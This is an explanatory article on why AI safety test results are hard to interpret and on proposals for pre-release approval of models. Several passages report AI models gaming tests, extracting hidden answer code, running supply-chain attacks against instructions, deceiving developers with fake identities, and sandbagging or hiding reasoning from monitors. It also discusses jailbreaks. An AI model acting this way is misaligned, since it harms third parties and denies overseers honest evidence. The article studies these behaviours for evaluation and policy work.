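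A high score can also be misleading if the model saw the answers during training, a problem called contamination. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in one attack it used two flaws that nobody had reported before. Astra could not have memorised those two flaws, so they are better evidence of its ability than the perfect score.

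### Why a low score proves less

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are harder to interpret than the successes of the models that followed it, because Sol may lack the ability to break in, or the evaluators may have failed to elicit it.

Money is one limit on elicitation. Models process text in small units called tokens, and evaluators usually cap how many a model may use. On an earlier practice network that requires 32 steps to take over, AISI found that models kept making progress as it raised the cap, up to 100 million tokens, the highest it tried. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168. If the institute had stopped every run at 70 million tokens, it would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures, unless the model had worked more efficiently under the limit. The results would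 then have understated what the model could do for a criminal willing to spend $200.

The task itself can also be faulty. El Filali and Bedar give the example of instructions that omit where the model should save a file, although the scoring program requires it to be in a particular place. A model that fails has guessed the wrong location, which is weak evidence of its ability.

What a test can find also depends on the evaluators' access to the model. Charnock and colleagues explain that outside evaluators who can only send questions and read answers may miss abilities they could find by retraining the model or examining its internals. Access to the model's written reasoning can help them distinguish a refusal or a low-effort attempt from a real inability.

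People can also dismiss a weakness too soon. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and at first thought attackers could not exploit them. After further analysis, its staff combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent and built an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

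Evaluators can make a low score more informative by spending more than the attackers they are worried about and raising the budget until extra spending stops raising the score. They can then report something like "with $5,000 per attempt and no filter, the model never got past the first server". This would give defenders a rough idea of the cost of an attack. The test would not support the much stronger claim that the model cannot hack.

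On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, which it had not yet released. By September it had concluded that the model did have this ability. Whether a company should have to act just because it cannot rule out danger depends on who bears the burden of proof.

### Three results for one model

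Sometimes the result depends on a scoring decision that few readers of the headline would notice. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon* on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes 50% of the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that a time horizon of ten hours does not mean that the model can run for ten hours.

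Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counted it as cheating when a model exploited a bug in the test or used a method the task did not allow. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (95 percent interval) | Closest question |
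|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, as METR normally does | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | How long a task can the model complete within the rules? |
| Discard them | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | How does it perform when it does not cheat? |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | How long a task can it get marked as complete, by any means? |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate Sol's ability, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The figure of over 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its test, and it includes credit for work the model did not do.

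But someone who wants to know whether Sol is safe to run inside a company might care less about the time horizon than about the cheating. For that person, the attempts METR marked as failures are the most useful part of the data. UK AISI said in July that every model it put through its hacking tests had tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 12.6 percent of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). METR warns that the wording of the instructions can affect these rates, so the two organisations' figures are not directly comparable.

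METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on the developer's own evidence because the independent measurement did not settle the question.

An imprecise result can be good enough if every plausible value leads to the same decision. METR tested an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to find out whether it added much risk of automating AI research or of copying itself and running outside human control. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. For Sol, the range under METR's normal scoring rule is 5 to 40 hours, and the choice of rule adds far more uncertainty.

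### The same questions in a different format

The format of a test's answers can change how safe a model appears. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models identical questions in multiple-choice and open-ended formats. When the models wrote their own answers, they scored about 5 percentage points better on a test of social bias and about 20 points better on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

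The models were the same throughout. A program recorded their choices in the multiple-choice version, while another AI model judged their written answers, so Gringras attributes the gap to the method of measurement rather than to a difference in underlying safety. One model scored 90 percent for avoiding bias when given a list of options and 99 percent without it. If a regulator had set a pass mark of 95 percent without specifying the format, whether that model passed would have depended on which format the tester used.

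In a larger experiment with 60,112 scored answers, Gringras tested how the software around a model affects its score. Under one arrangement, which splits a task among several copies of a model and combines their work, measured safety fell by an average of 7.3 points. The effect varied widely, and on sycophancy Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse while Llama 4 did 18.8 points better. Gringras concludes that evaluators need to test each configuration separately, and that a single combined safety score is too unreliable a basis for deciding whether a model can be released.

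These experiments covered bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and excessive refusals, so they do not show that tests of hacking or weapons knowledge are equally sensitive to format. Gringras also built the experiment mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, and wants an independent team to repeat the work. But a regulator could deal with the problem fairly easily by specifying the answer format, the scoring method and the surrounding software in the rule, along with the pass mark.

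### Testing whether people do better with a model

Whether a model helps beginners do something dangerous depends partly on the beginners, but evaluators often test only the model. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions from the testing company Scale AI and the US government's centre, covers topics with both harmless and harmful uses. Models get about half the questions right and the best get about 67 percent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale's research lead said the aim was partly to study how much help a novice could get from a model. But a correct answer helps a novice only if the novice knows what to ask, recognises when the model is wrong and can do the physical work.

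Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this directly. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory. Each participant worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who was in which group. The AI models ran without their safety filters.

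In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group. Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The models in the trial had scored well on biology tests, so Hong and colleagues suggest that such tests may overestimate how much a model helps beginners in a laboratory. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

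The AI may still have made a difference. Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to succeed. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they combined data from all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 times.

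The answer also depends on which part of the work the test measures. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. So AI may have helped beginners get further without helping them finish in the time available.

The trial is good evidence about ordinary novices using the models of mid-2025, but a government worried about a determined attacker needs different evidence. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of those in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. They also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would. Hong and colleagues say the results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, and the models are now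 more than a year old. A committee deciding on a release today could reuse the trial's design, but it would need new results, probably from a larger group or over a longer period.

### Two rankings of the same models

Two tests of GPT-6 Astra's propensities, both published in September 2026, appear to contradict each other. Before Astra's release, UK AISI put it in a simulated security exercise with the hacking filters off and watched whether it attacked software outside the exercise. Astra completed a *supply-chain attack*, which means slipping harmful code into software that other people rely on, in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against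 accurate security reviews.

OpenAI, on the other hand, found that Astra was better behaved than Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes running both models in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. That is about one flag per 1,600 tasks for Astra and one per 740 for Sol.

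Both rankings could be correct, because which model is better aligned depends on the work it is given. Most programming work gives a model little reason to attack anyone, whereas a difficult hacking exercise gives it both a reason and an opportunity. OpenAI's test would be more useful to a business that wants an assistant for routine coding, and UK AISI's to a laboratory about to run Astra in hacking exercises.

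The setup of the exercise also affected UK AISI's results. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval. If a person had been there to say no, Astra might have attacked less often. However, it still carried out some complete attacks after the institute changed the instructions to explicitly limit the exercise to certain local systems.

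### When a model recognises the test

Testing a model's propensities is useful only if the model behaves in the test roughly as it would elsewhere. A model that recognizes the test may behave differently, just as a restaurant inspection announced in advance shows how clean the kitchen can be rather than how clean it normally is.

Suppose a model breaks the rules in 5 percent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. Evaluators would see it break the rules in 0.5 percent of tests, a tenth of the true rate. Running ten times as many tests would make their estimate more precise, but it would still be close to 0.5 percent.

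A test can also overstate the risk, because a model that believes it is in a simulation might attack more freely than it would outside one. UK AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its results on Astra. After reviewing the records and earlier incidents, it concluded only that it was "possible" the model would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder for this reason, and also because models more often exploit loopholes in tests. They warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. A model that recognises a capability test could deliberately do badly, so even a carefully run test could underestimate what it can do.

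Evaluators can look for signs of this in the reasoning that models write as they work, but this evidence may be getting weaker. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being caught. Some of the drop in flags from Sol to Astra might therefore be due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed, although OpenAI saw this kind of evasion mostly when it had told the model to evade.

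METR found Sol's fairly open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to hide them. METR says that pre-release tests cannot distinguish real improvement from better concealment, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems. Evaluators would need to know, for instance, whether training had rewarded the model for concealing its reasoning.

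Realistic tests reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. OpenAI, for example, has used its own staff's coding tasks, which look more like real work than invented scenarios do. Developers can also keep monitoring a model after release, when it is no longer being tested. That evidence arrives too late to inform the release decision, but it can show whether the decision was a mistake.

### What an audit of documents can add

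An auditor who reads a developer's records can learn things that no test of the model would reveal. According to Charnock and colleagues, outsiders can interpret a company's results more accurately if they know how it ran the tests and which version of the model it used. Continued access to the same version lets them repeat the tests, which makes it harder for the company to publish only its best results.

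The changes to Astra's system card show why this is useful. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added an explanation of which alignment tests it had built after training the model. The timing affects the tests' validity, because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training and badly on an unfamiliar one. Later in September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had configured the earlier tests wrongly. An outside auditor with the settings and logs might have found both problems before the release.

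But records are evidence only of what people did and wrote. If Larch's developer tested the wrong version of its filter and documented the test perfectly, an auditor who checked only that the paperwork was complete would find nothing wrong. Someone also has to ask whether the test was valid for the claim. El Filali and Bedar recommend keeping the test questions, thresholds and scoring rules as part of a company's evidence of compliance. They warn that without these, accountability turns into informal judgement and justification after the fact.

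### What no failures in 3,000 trials means

In September, OpenAI added a caution to Astra's system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Some arithmetic shows how much a clean record can establish.

Suppose testers send Larch 3,000 harmful requests, chosen at random from the kinds its users will send, and the filter stops every one. The true failure rate could still be above zero, since the testers may have been lucky. If the filter really failed once in every 1,000 requests, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. At higher failure rates the chance would be smaller still. Statisticians therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 0.1 percent. A shortcut called the *rule of three* gives the same answer:

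upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials = 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1 percent

If users send 10 million similar requests, a failure rate of 0.1 percent allows 10,000 failures. To show with the same confidence that there would be at most ten, a rate of one in a million, testers would need to run 3 million trials without a failure. Ten thousand failures might be tolerable if each one produced a rude joke, but not if each one gave useful help with an attack on a hospital.

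The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the 3,000 requests were 100 requests repeated 30 times each, and the filter always treated the same request the same way, the testers would have only 100 independent trials. The upper bound would then be about 3 percent, which allows 300,000 failures in 10 million uses.

The rule of three also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones. OpenAI deliberately builds some of its tests from difficult cases and warns readers not to treat the scores as estimates of how often problems occur in ordinary use. Hard cases are useful for finding weaknesses and comparing models, but evaluators cannot apply the rule of three to the results to predict how often a model will fail in ordinary use.

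Attackers break both assumptions because they do not send random requests and they learn from each refusal. Suppose one unusual phrase always defeats Larch's filter but appears in only one in a million random requests. The 3,000 trials would have a 99.7 percent chance of missing it. An attacker who found it by experimenting could defeat the filter every time. The testers' bound of 0.1 percent would be correct for random requests but would not apply to that attacker.

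Testers can imitate this by adapting too. In one of its tests of resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI gives an automated attacker a fixed number of attempts and counts the model as successful only if it withstands all of them. Other testers measure how much effort a jailbreak takes. UK AISI's experts needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system the institute had tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass, so a pass-or-fail result would have hidden the improvement.

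Measures of effort can go out of date quickly. In February 2026, two months after that announcement, AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that takes an expert several hours to defeat may take much less effort once someone has automated the work.

### False alarms and false clearances

Even a valid test will sometimes be wrong about a model. Suppose a government screens 100 models, 10 of them unsafe, with a test that correctly classifies 90 percent of unsafe models and 90 percent of safe ones.

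| | Test raises an alarm | Test clears the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe models** | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| **Safe models** | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| **Total** | 18 | 82 | 100 |

The test classifies 90 of the 100 models correctly, but half of its 18 alarms are false. Safe models are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces as many alarms as the unsafe models do. If 50 of the 100 models were unsafe, the same test would raise 45 true alarms and only 5 false ones. With only 10 unsafe models, a clearance is more reliable than an alarm, since just 1 of the 82 cleared models is unsafe, though that model could do more damage than all nine false alarms combined.

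Evaluators can reduce the number of unsafe models they miss by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse, by changing the score at which the test raises an alarm. A stricter threshold might catch 99 percent of unsafe models but clear only 70 percent of safe ones. If 10 of every 100 models were unsafe, each round of testing 100 models would produce 27 false alarms, and an unsafe model would get through about once every ten rounds.

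For preparedness, that would probably be a good trade, because a false alarm leads hospitals to repair weaknesses sooner than they needed to, while a false clearance leaves them unprepared for an attack. The strict version would also suit many decisions about operating a model inside a company, if staff respond to an alarm only by cutting the internet connection while they investigate. The same is true of a capability test used to decide how strong a filter to build, since a false alarm leads to an unnecessarily strong filter and a false clearance to one that is too weak.

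The choice is harder when an alarm blocks a release. Each false alarm keeps a safe product from its users, who may include hospitals and banks trying to defend themselves. Under the strict version, the government would wrongly block 27 models out of 100. A false clearance could expose the public to serious harm. How to weigh these errors depends on the size of the possible harm and on whether anyone can withdraw the model later, which is impossible once its developer has published the weights.

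When an audit checks whether a developer's claims are true, a false alarm means publicly accusing an honest company, and a false clearance gives customers unjustified confidence. An auditor might want strong evidence before announcing either conclusion, and could otherwise report "not confirmed". In an audit of process, false alarms matter most if they lead directly to fines, since a company that followed the rules would be fined for the auditor's error.

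A second test can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose the government runs a different test, also 90 percent accurate, on the 18 models the first test flagged. On average, it would confirm 8.1 of the nine true alarms and only 0.9 of the nine false ones, so nine out of ten remaining alarms would be correct. But it would also clear 0.9 of the unsafe models the first test had caught, raising the number of false clearances from 1 to 1.9.

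These figures hold only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both use the same practice network and it is missing a route, or if a model recognises both as tests, the second result adds little. It is better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as an attack on the product and an audit of how the company uses it.

Nobody knows the figures in the table for AI models. A medical researcher can find out how often a cancer test is wrong by following patients until it becomes clear who has the disease. Regulators have few advanced models to learn from, and a model that has caused no serious harm so far may still be dangerous. They can still gather some of this evidence by testing models that developers have deliberately given a hidden ability or fault, and recording how often evaluators miss it.

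## Deciding what a result triggers and who must prove what

How accurate a test has to be depends on what its result triggers. If Larch's hacking score only leads hospitals to update their software, a rough score is enough. If the same score can keep Larch off the market, its developer will reasonably ask who measured it, how they did it, and where to appeal.

### Four possible consequences

A test result can lead to permission to release a model, conditions on its release, a warning to people at risk, or no action beyond informing officials.

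| Consequence | Quality of evidence | Speed | Independence | Right of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Permission**: the developer may not release the model until an official agrees | High: tests of the finished product that officials could defend in court | A fixed deadline, because the product waits during the review | Testers and officials with no stake in the developer, its rivals or the model | Written reasons and a quick hearing before someone who did not make the decision |
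| **Conditions**: the developer may release the model with, say, a stronger filter | Evidence of a particular weakness, and that the condition would reduce it | Before launch, and again when the safeguard changes | The developer can run the tests if an outsider can repeat them | A review of whether the condition is necessary, which can stay in force meanwhile |
| **Warning**: defenders learn what attackers may soon be able to do | Enough to make preparing worthwhile, even if it is uncertain | Hours or days | Less important than skill, but the developer must not be able to suppress the warning | Correction of errors afterwards; a way for defenders left out to ask for access |
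| **Information only**: officials learn about the model | Modest, if the testers explain the limits | Regular enough to show trends | Helpful but not essential | A chance for the developer to correct the record |

Requiring permission to release a model is the most demanding option, because a refusal can let a competitor take the market. One critic quoted by Attack of the Fanboy, a news site, said it could matter a great deal if one company got approval weeks or months before its rival. The choice of tester also matters. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, criticises plans to have the National Security Agency test models, because its evaluations are classified. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, makes its evaluations public, and people can challenge its decisions in court. An intelligence agency might also want to use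 a model that is good at hacking, which is a reason not to make it the only judge of whether the model can be released to the public.

A condition works only if someone can enforce it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) found a gap in the June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act. The government could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or hand over records, but the developer might not have to act on what the auditor found. Under that draft, Larch's developer might not have to change anything even if an auditor found that attackers open new accounts when monitoring shuts them out.

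Allowing an appeal before a warning is issued would do more harm than good, because hospitals would stay exposed during the appeal. The people most likely to have a grievance are defenders who never got the warning. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that when officials help choose which "trusted partners" see a model early, they can favor some organizations over others, and those left out may be less prepared for an attack.

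Testing meant to gather information can become a condition of release. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, reportedly feared that voluntary reviews would become a de facto licensing system. Officials can reduce this risk by agreeing not to block a release because of an informal result until they have repeated the test to the standard required for a refusal.

### When the result is unclear

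In the hospital test at the start, 12 successes in 50 attempts did not settle whether the model's true success rate was above or below the 20 percent threshold. What happens next depends on the *burden of proof*, the rule for which side must prove its case.

Suppose the law requires 95 percent confidence and the model attempts a task 50 times. If the developer has to show that the model's true success rate is below 20 percent, the model can succeed at most 5 times. If the government has to show that the rate is above 20 percent, it needs at least 16 successes. With 6 to 15 successes, neither side can prove its case, so a model that succeeded 12 times would stay off the market if the developer had the burden of proof and go on sale if the government had it.

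More testing narrows the range of inconclusive scores, to roughly 17 to 23 percent with 500 attempts. But no number of attempts would settle whether the practice network resembles a real hospital's. A law that makes no provision for such doubts in effect resolves them in the developer's favour.

Deadlines also determine who bears the burden of proof. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could release its model if the government's review ran late, so a shortage of government testers would help developers. The shortage could be serious. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent period in which companies released six models in three months. At that rate, an institute would have about six reviews under way at any time if each took 90 days, and about two if each took 30. A developer could also gain by answering questions slowly, unless the law paused the deadline while officials waited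 for its replies.

The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has the opposite default. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, developers could not train, modify or newly deploy advanced systems until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. If an administration hired nobody, the pause would last indefinitely, whereas under the American AI Security Act every model would be let through.

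A law can also shift the burden of proof over time. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary stop a model before justifying the order. According to the *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the developer could then request a fast hearing at which the secretary would have to justify it. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, says provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, while final orders would generally last up to 90 days and be renewable. This seems sensible for a danger that could cause harm before a hearing, but it would be a poor approach to routine releases, because officials could stop a model before proving anything.

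### What drug-style approval assumes

Drug regulation is the best-known system that puts the burden of proof on the developer, and many people have proposed copying it for AI. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed design and notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the head of the RAND research institute, Jason Matheny, told the US Senate they supported licensing. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, sees the appeal of making companies vet their systems before release, but warns that approval could become "check-box certification" and that companies could capture the regulator.

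Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, examined the comparison in a preliminary essay, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to experiment on a new product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may sell it. Charging a fee for a licence would not qualify, because it requires no experiment. Inspecting a factory would not qualify either, unless a new product had to wait for the result before going on sale.

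A drug company tests a new drug on animals, then on healthy people to look for toxic effects, and then on patients to find out whether it is safe and works. It sends the regulator a large file of results, and the regulator decides whether to approve the drug. After approval, the regulator can order more trials, change the label or withdraw the drug.

Carpenter explains that this process relies on conditions that people rarely notice because medicine has had them for so long:

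- The regulator can identify the product, which is usually a particular molecule.
- It knows which company is responsible.
- It can tell that the company is developing a drug and running trials, and it can see the results.
- Doctors know most of what could go wrong, can count the cases and can estimate how likely they are.
- There are few enough companies for the regulator to keep track of them.

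The fourth condition can take a lot of work to meet. Medicine took a century or more to reach the point where doctors can detect liver damage with blood tests and scans, so that a regulator can compare how often it occurs in patients who took the drug and patients who did not.

The system also encourages companies to cooperate, because their newest drugs earn the most and they need the regulator's trust for the next application. That incentive might well carry over to AI developers, whose newest models attract the most attention and customers. But it weakens once the regulator approves a product. Carpenter cites a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research five years later. A regime that approved AI models on the promise of later tests would probably have the same difficulty, and companies replace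 AI models much sooner than drugs.

### Where AI fits badly

People constantly modify AI models, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same after approval. Low-rank adaptation, for example, changes a model's behaviour with little compute by training a small set of additional numbers. If every adapted version of Larch needed approval, the regulator might have too many to examine and miss the dangerous ones. If only the original needed approval, someone could undo its refusal training without scrutiny. Carpenter suggests developing standard tests for a set of base models and then working out how to adapt those tests to new variants.

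One could object that AI testing is more like a bank stress test than a drug trial, since a stress test looks for the point at which something breaks and does not need thousands of identical cases. Carpenter takes this seriously but knows of no financial regulator that requires a stress test before a company can release a product. Someone would also still have to decide which failures should block a model's release. Every system UK AISI had tested by late 2025 was vulnerable to some jailbreak, so a rule to refuse any model that was successfully attacked would have blocked all of them.

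Deep uncertainty about harm is a bigger obstacle. Carpenter illustrates it with a simple model that insurers use:

total harm = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N

N is the number of accidents in a period, and each Y is the cost of one of them. To use the formula, an insurer needs some idea of both. Economists speak of *Knightian uncertainty* when people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. For advanced AI, even the list may be incomplete. Past accidents are also a poor guide to the worst case, because people tend to assume that nothing can be worse than what has already happened.

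This argument is strongest against a certificate that a model is safe in general. It is weaker against a claim like the one Larch's developer made, which covers one harm, one product and 12 months. A regulator could approve or reject that claim without a complete list of everything AI might do. But a law that promised "safe AI" would promise more than the regulator had checked.

Finally, the risks can spread. A drug mainly harms the people who take it, whereas Larch could harm hospital patients who never use it. If one country had strict tests, developers could move to another with looser ones, and the danger would still cross the border. Carpenter therefore thinks common international rules would matter far more for AI than they do for medicine. Refusing approval also removes less of the danger than it does for a drug. A rejected drug generally goes unused, but without strong security someone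 could steal a rejected model and use it.

When Carpenter wrote in January 2024, it was unclear how many organisations would be able to build the most advanced models. He thought approval would be more feasible if there were few. The United States now has five major developers, so by that measure the prospects for approval there have improved. His worry that regulators cannot see what happens during development looks more serious after the attack on Hugging Face, which came mostly from a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

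### What Carpenter would try first

Carpenter leaves open the possibility of approval but suggests that governments start with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, and use them to find out what a regulator could realistically measure. Governments would learn how good companies' evidence is, whether harms follow patterns, and how much each additional reporting duty costs. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that could serve as such a first stage.

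A 1906 U.S. law let the government remove bad drugs from sale but not approve new ones. Congress added an approval requirement in 1938, after a series of crises and advances in pharmacology. In 1962 it also required proof that drugs work. By then the FDA had developed many of the methods it needed to judge whether they did.

Some of the tools he discusses are specific to uncertain risks. One is "speculative pathology", in which people and AI models write detailed scenarios of harms that have not happened yet, much as armies hold war games. He adds that one horrifying scenario should not automatically justify the strictest response, and that the exercise should consider how people would react. Another is the *surrogate endpoint*, an early sign that stands in for the outcome people care about. Cancer regulators often approve drugs because tumours shrink, without waiting to see whether patients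 live longer, though critics doubt that every drug approved this way delivers the promised benefit. Success at jailbreaking might serve as a similar sign for AI, but the link between sign and outcome would be even less certain, since there are few catastrophes to check it against.

Learning gradually may come too late to prevent severe harm, and Carpenter acknowledges that the most severe harms could create conditions that are hard to escape. Someone who thinks such harm is likely within a year or two has a reason to want a veto now, even a badly designed one, while someone who expects it to take decades can wait for better measurements.

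### "Just like an FDA drug"

In May 2026 the United States briefly seemed likely to regulate some AI models like drugs. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order covering future models that might create vulnerabilities. Under the order, these models would be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

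The White House backed away from Hassett's remarks the same day. Its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). Other officials said the remarks had been taken out of context.

The draft order that leaked later that month was very unlike drug approval. It offered companies a voluntary process in which the government would see a model 90 days before launch, and it ruled out mandatory licensing. President Trump still called off the signing on 21 May, hours before it was due, saying the order "could have been a blocker". On 2 June he signed a version that shortened the period to at most 30 days and also ruled out mandatory licensing. A month later Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House AI adviser, said, "There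 will not be an FDA for AI" (PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’*).

Hassett had described a permission system in which the developer bears the burden of proof, but the draft mainly described a warning system in which early access helps defenders repair their software. Trump's objection that the order might block companies would have been sound against Hassett's version, but the draft gave officials no power to block anything. Frazier and Rozenshtein concede that a voluntary 90-day wait could still have delayed the companies that took part, but they thought the security benefits justified the delay.

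### The case against approval

Castro argues against Hassett's idea in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. He accepts that models like Anthropic's Mythos create real cybersecurity risks. But he considers AI models more like software, publishing or speech than drugs, and the United States generally punishes unlawful speech after publication instead of requiring permission beforehand.

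The comparison with speech is persuasive against a government that wants to check a model's opinions, as China's does. It is less persuasive against testing whether a model can hack into a hospital, and it has little bearing on a model that attacks another company's servers while its developer is testing it. The FDA already approves medical devices that contain AI, so software can be subject to approval. Governments can also combine approval with penalties after the fact. Carpenter notes that many industries have both, and Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators wanted both a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models.

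Castro also argues that approval would be too slow. Developers often produce new models within months, while safety reviews for new aircraft take five to nine years. No proposal described here would take nearly that long, but a short deadline would rule out some kinds of evidence. The biology trial with human participants took eight weeks, so a government could not get that kind of evidence in 30 days. A capability test might fit in that time, which would push officials towards judging deployment on evidence about capability.

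His point about foreign models is stronger. If a developer abroad published a model as capable as Larch for anyone to download, blocking Larch would do little to stop determined attackers. The same reasoning made Larch look safe when the baseline was the models already on sale. It is a good argument when the aim is to keep a dangerous ability away from criminals, but it works less well when the aim is to ensure that a particular product is safe for its own customers, or that a developer's agents stay out of other people's computers.

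Castro expects a veto to make technical decisions political. He cites the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and says it would have looked very different if the government could easily have held up all of Anthropic's commercial releases. This concern applies to any power to stop a model, whatever the test measures. But officials can still find a way to stop a model if the law leaves that power out. Ten days after Trump signed the order that disclaimed licensing, his administration used export controls to cut off an Anthropic model. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime with no due process for the company.

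Castro would give CAISI more money to evaluate models and develop safeguards, and would help organisations repair insecure software. Both would serve preparedness well, but neither would settle what should happen if CAISI found a serious danger in a product and its developer decided to sell it anyway.

### Review without consequences

Emma Hatheway, a technology policy student at Columbia University, made nearly the opposite criticism the day after Hassett spoke. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) argues that a review with no consequences is not meaningful oversight. She also objects to letting the reviewed companies help design the review, and to relying on whichever chief executive happens to be in charge.

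She is right if the review is supposed to protect the public from unsafe products, since the developer could ignore the review. Her criticism is weaker against a review meant to warn hospitals, as long as the hospitals hear about the weaknesses and can afford to fix them.

Hatheway proposes a network of independent institutes, with their own funding and computers, that would test models before and after release and publish the results. The network would be a good way to check developers' claims, and it would cover neglected subjects such as privacy. But the institutes would have no power to stop a release, so by her own standard they would need a regulator or a court to act on their findings.

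### Anthropic's proposal for a power to block

Anthropic has asked for a law that would let the government stop the company's products. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, and wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

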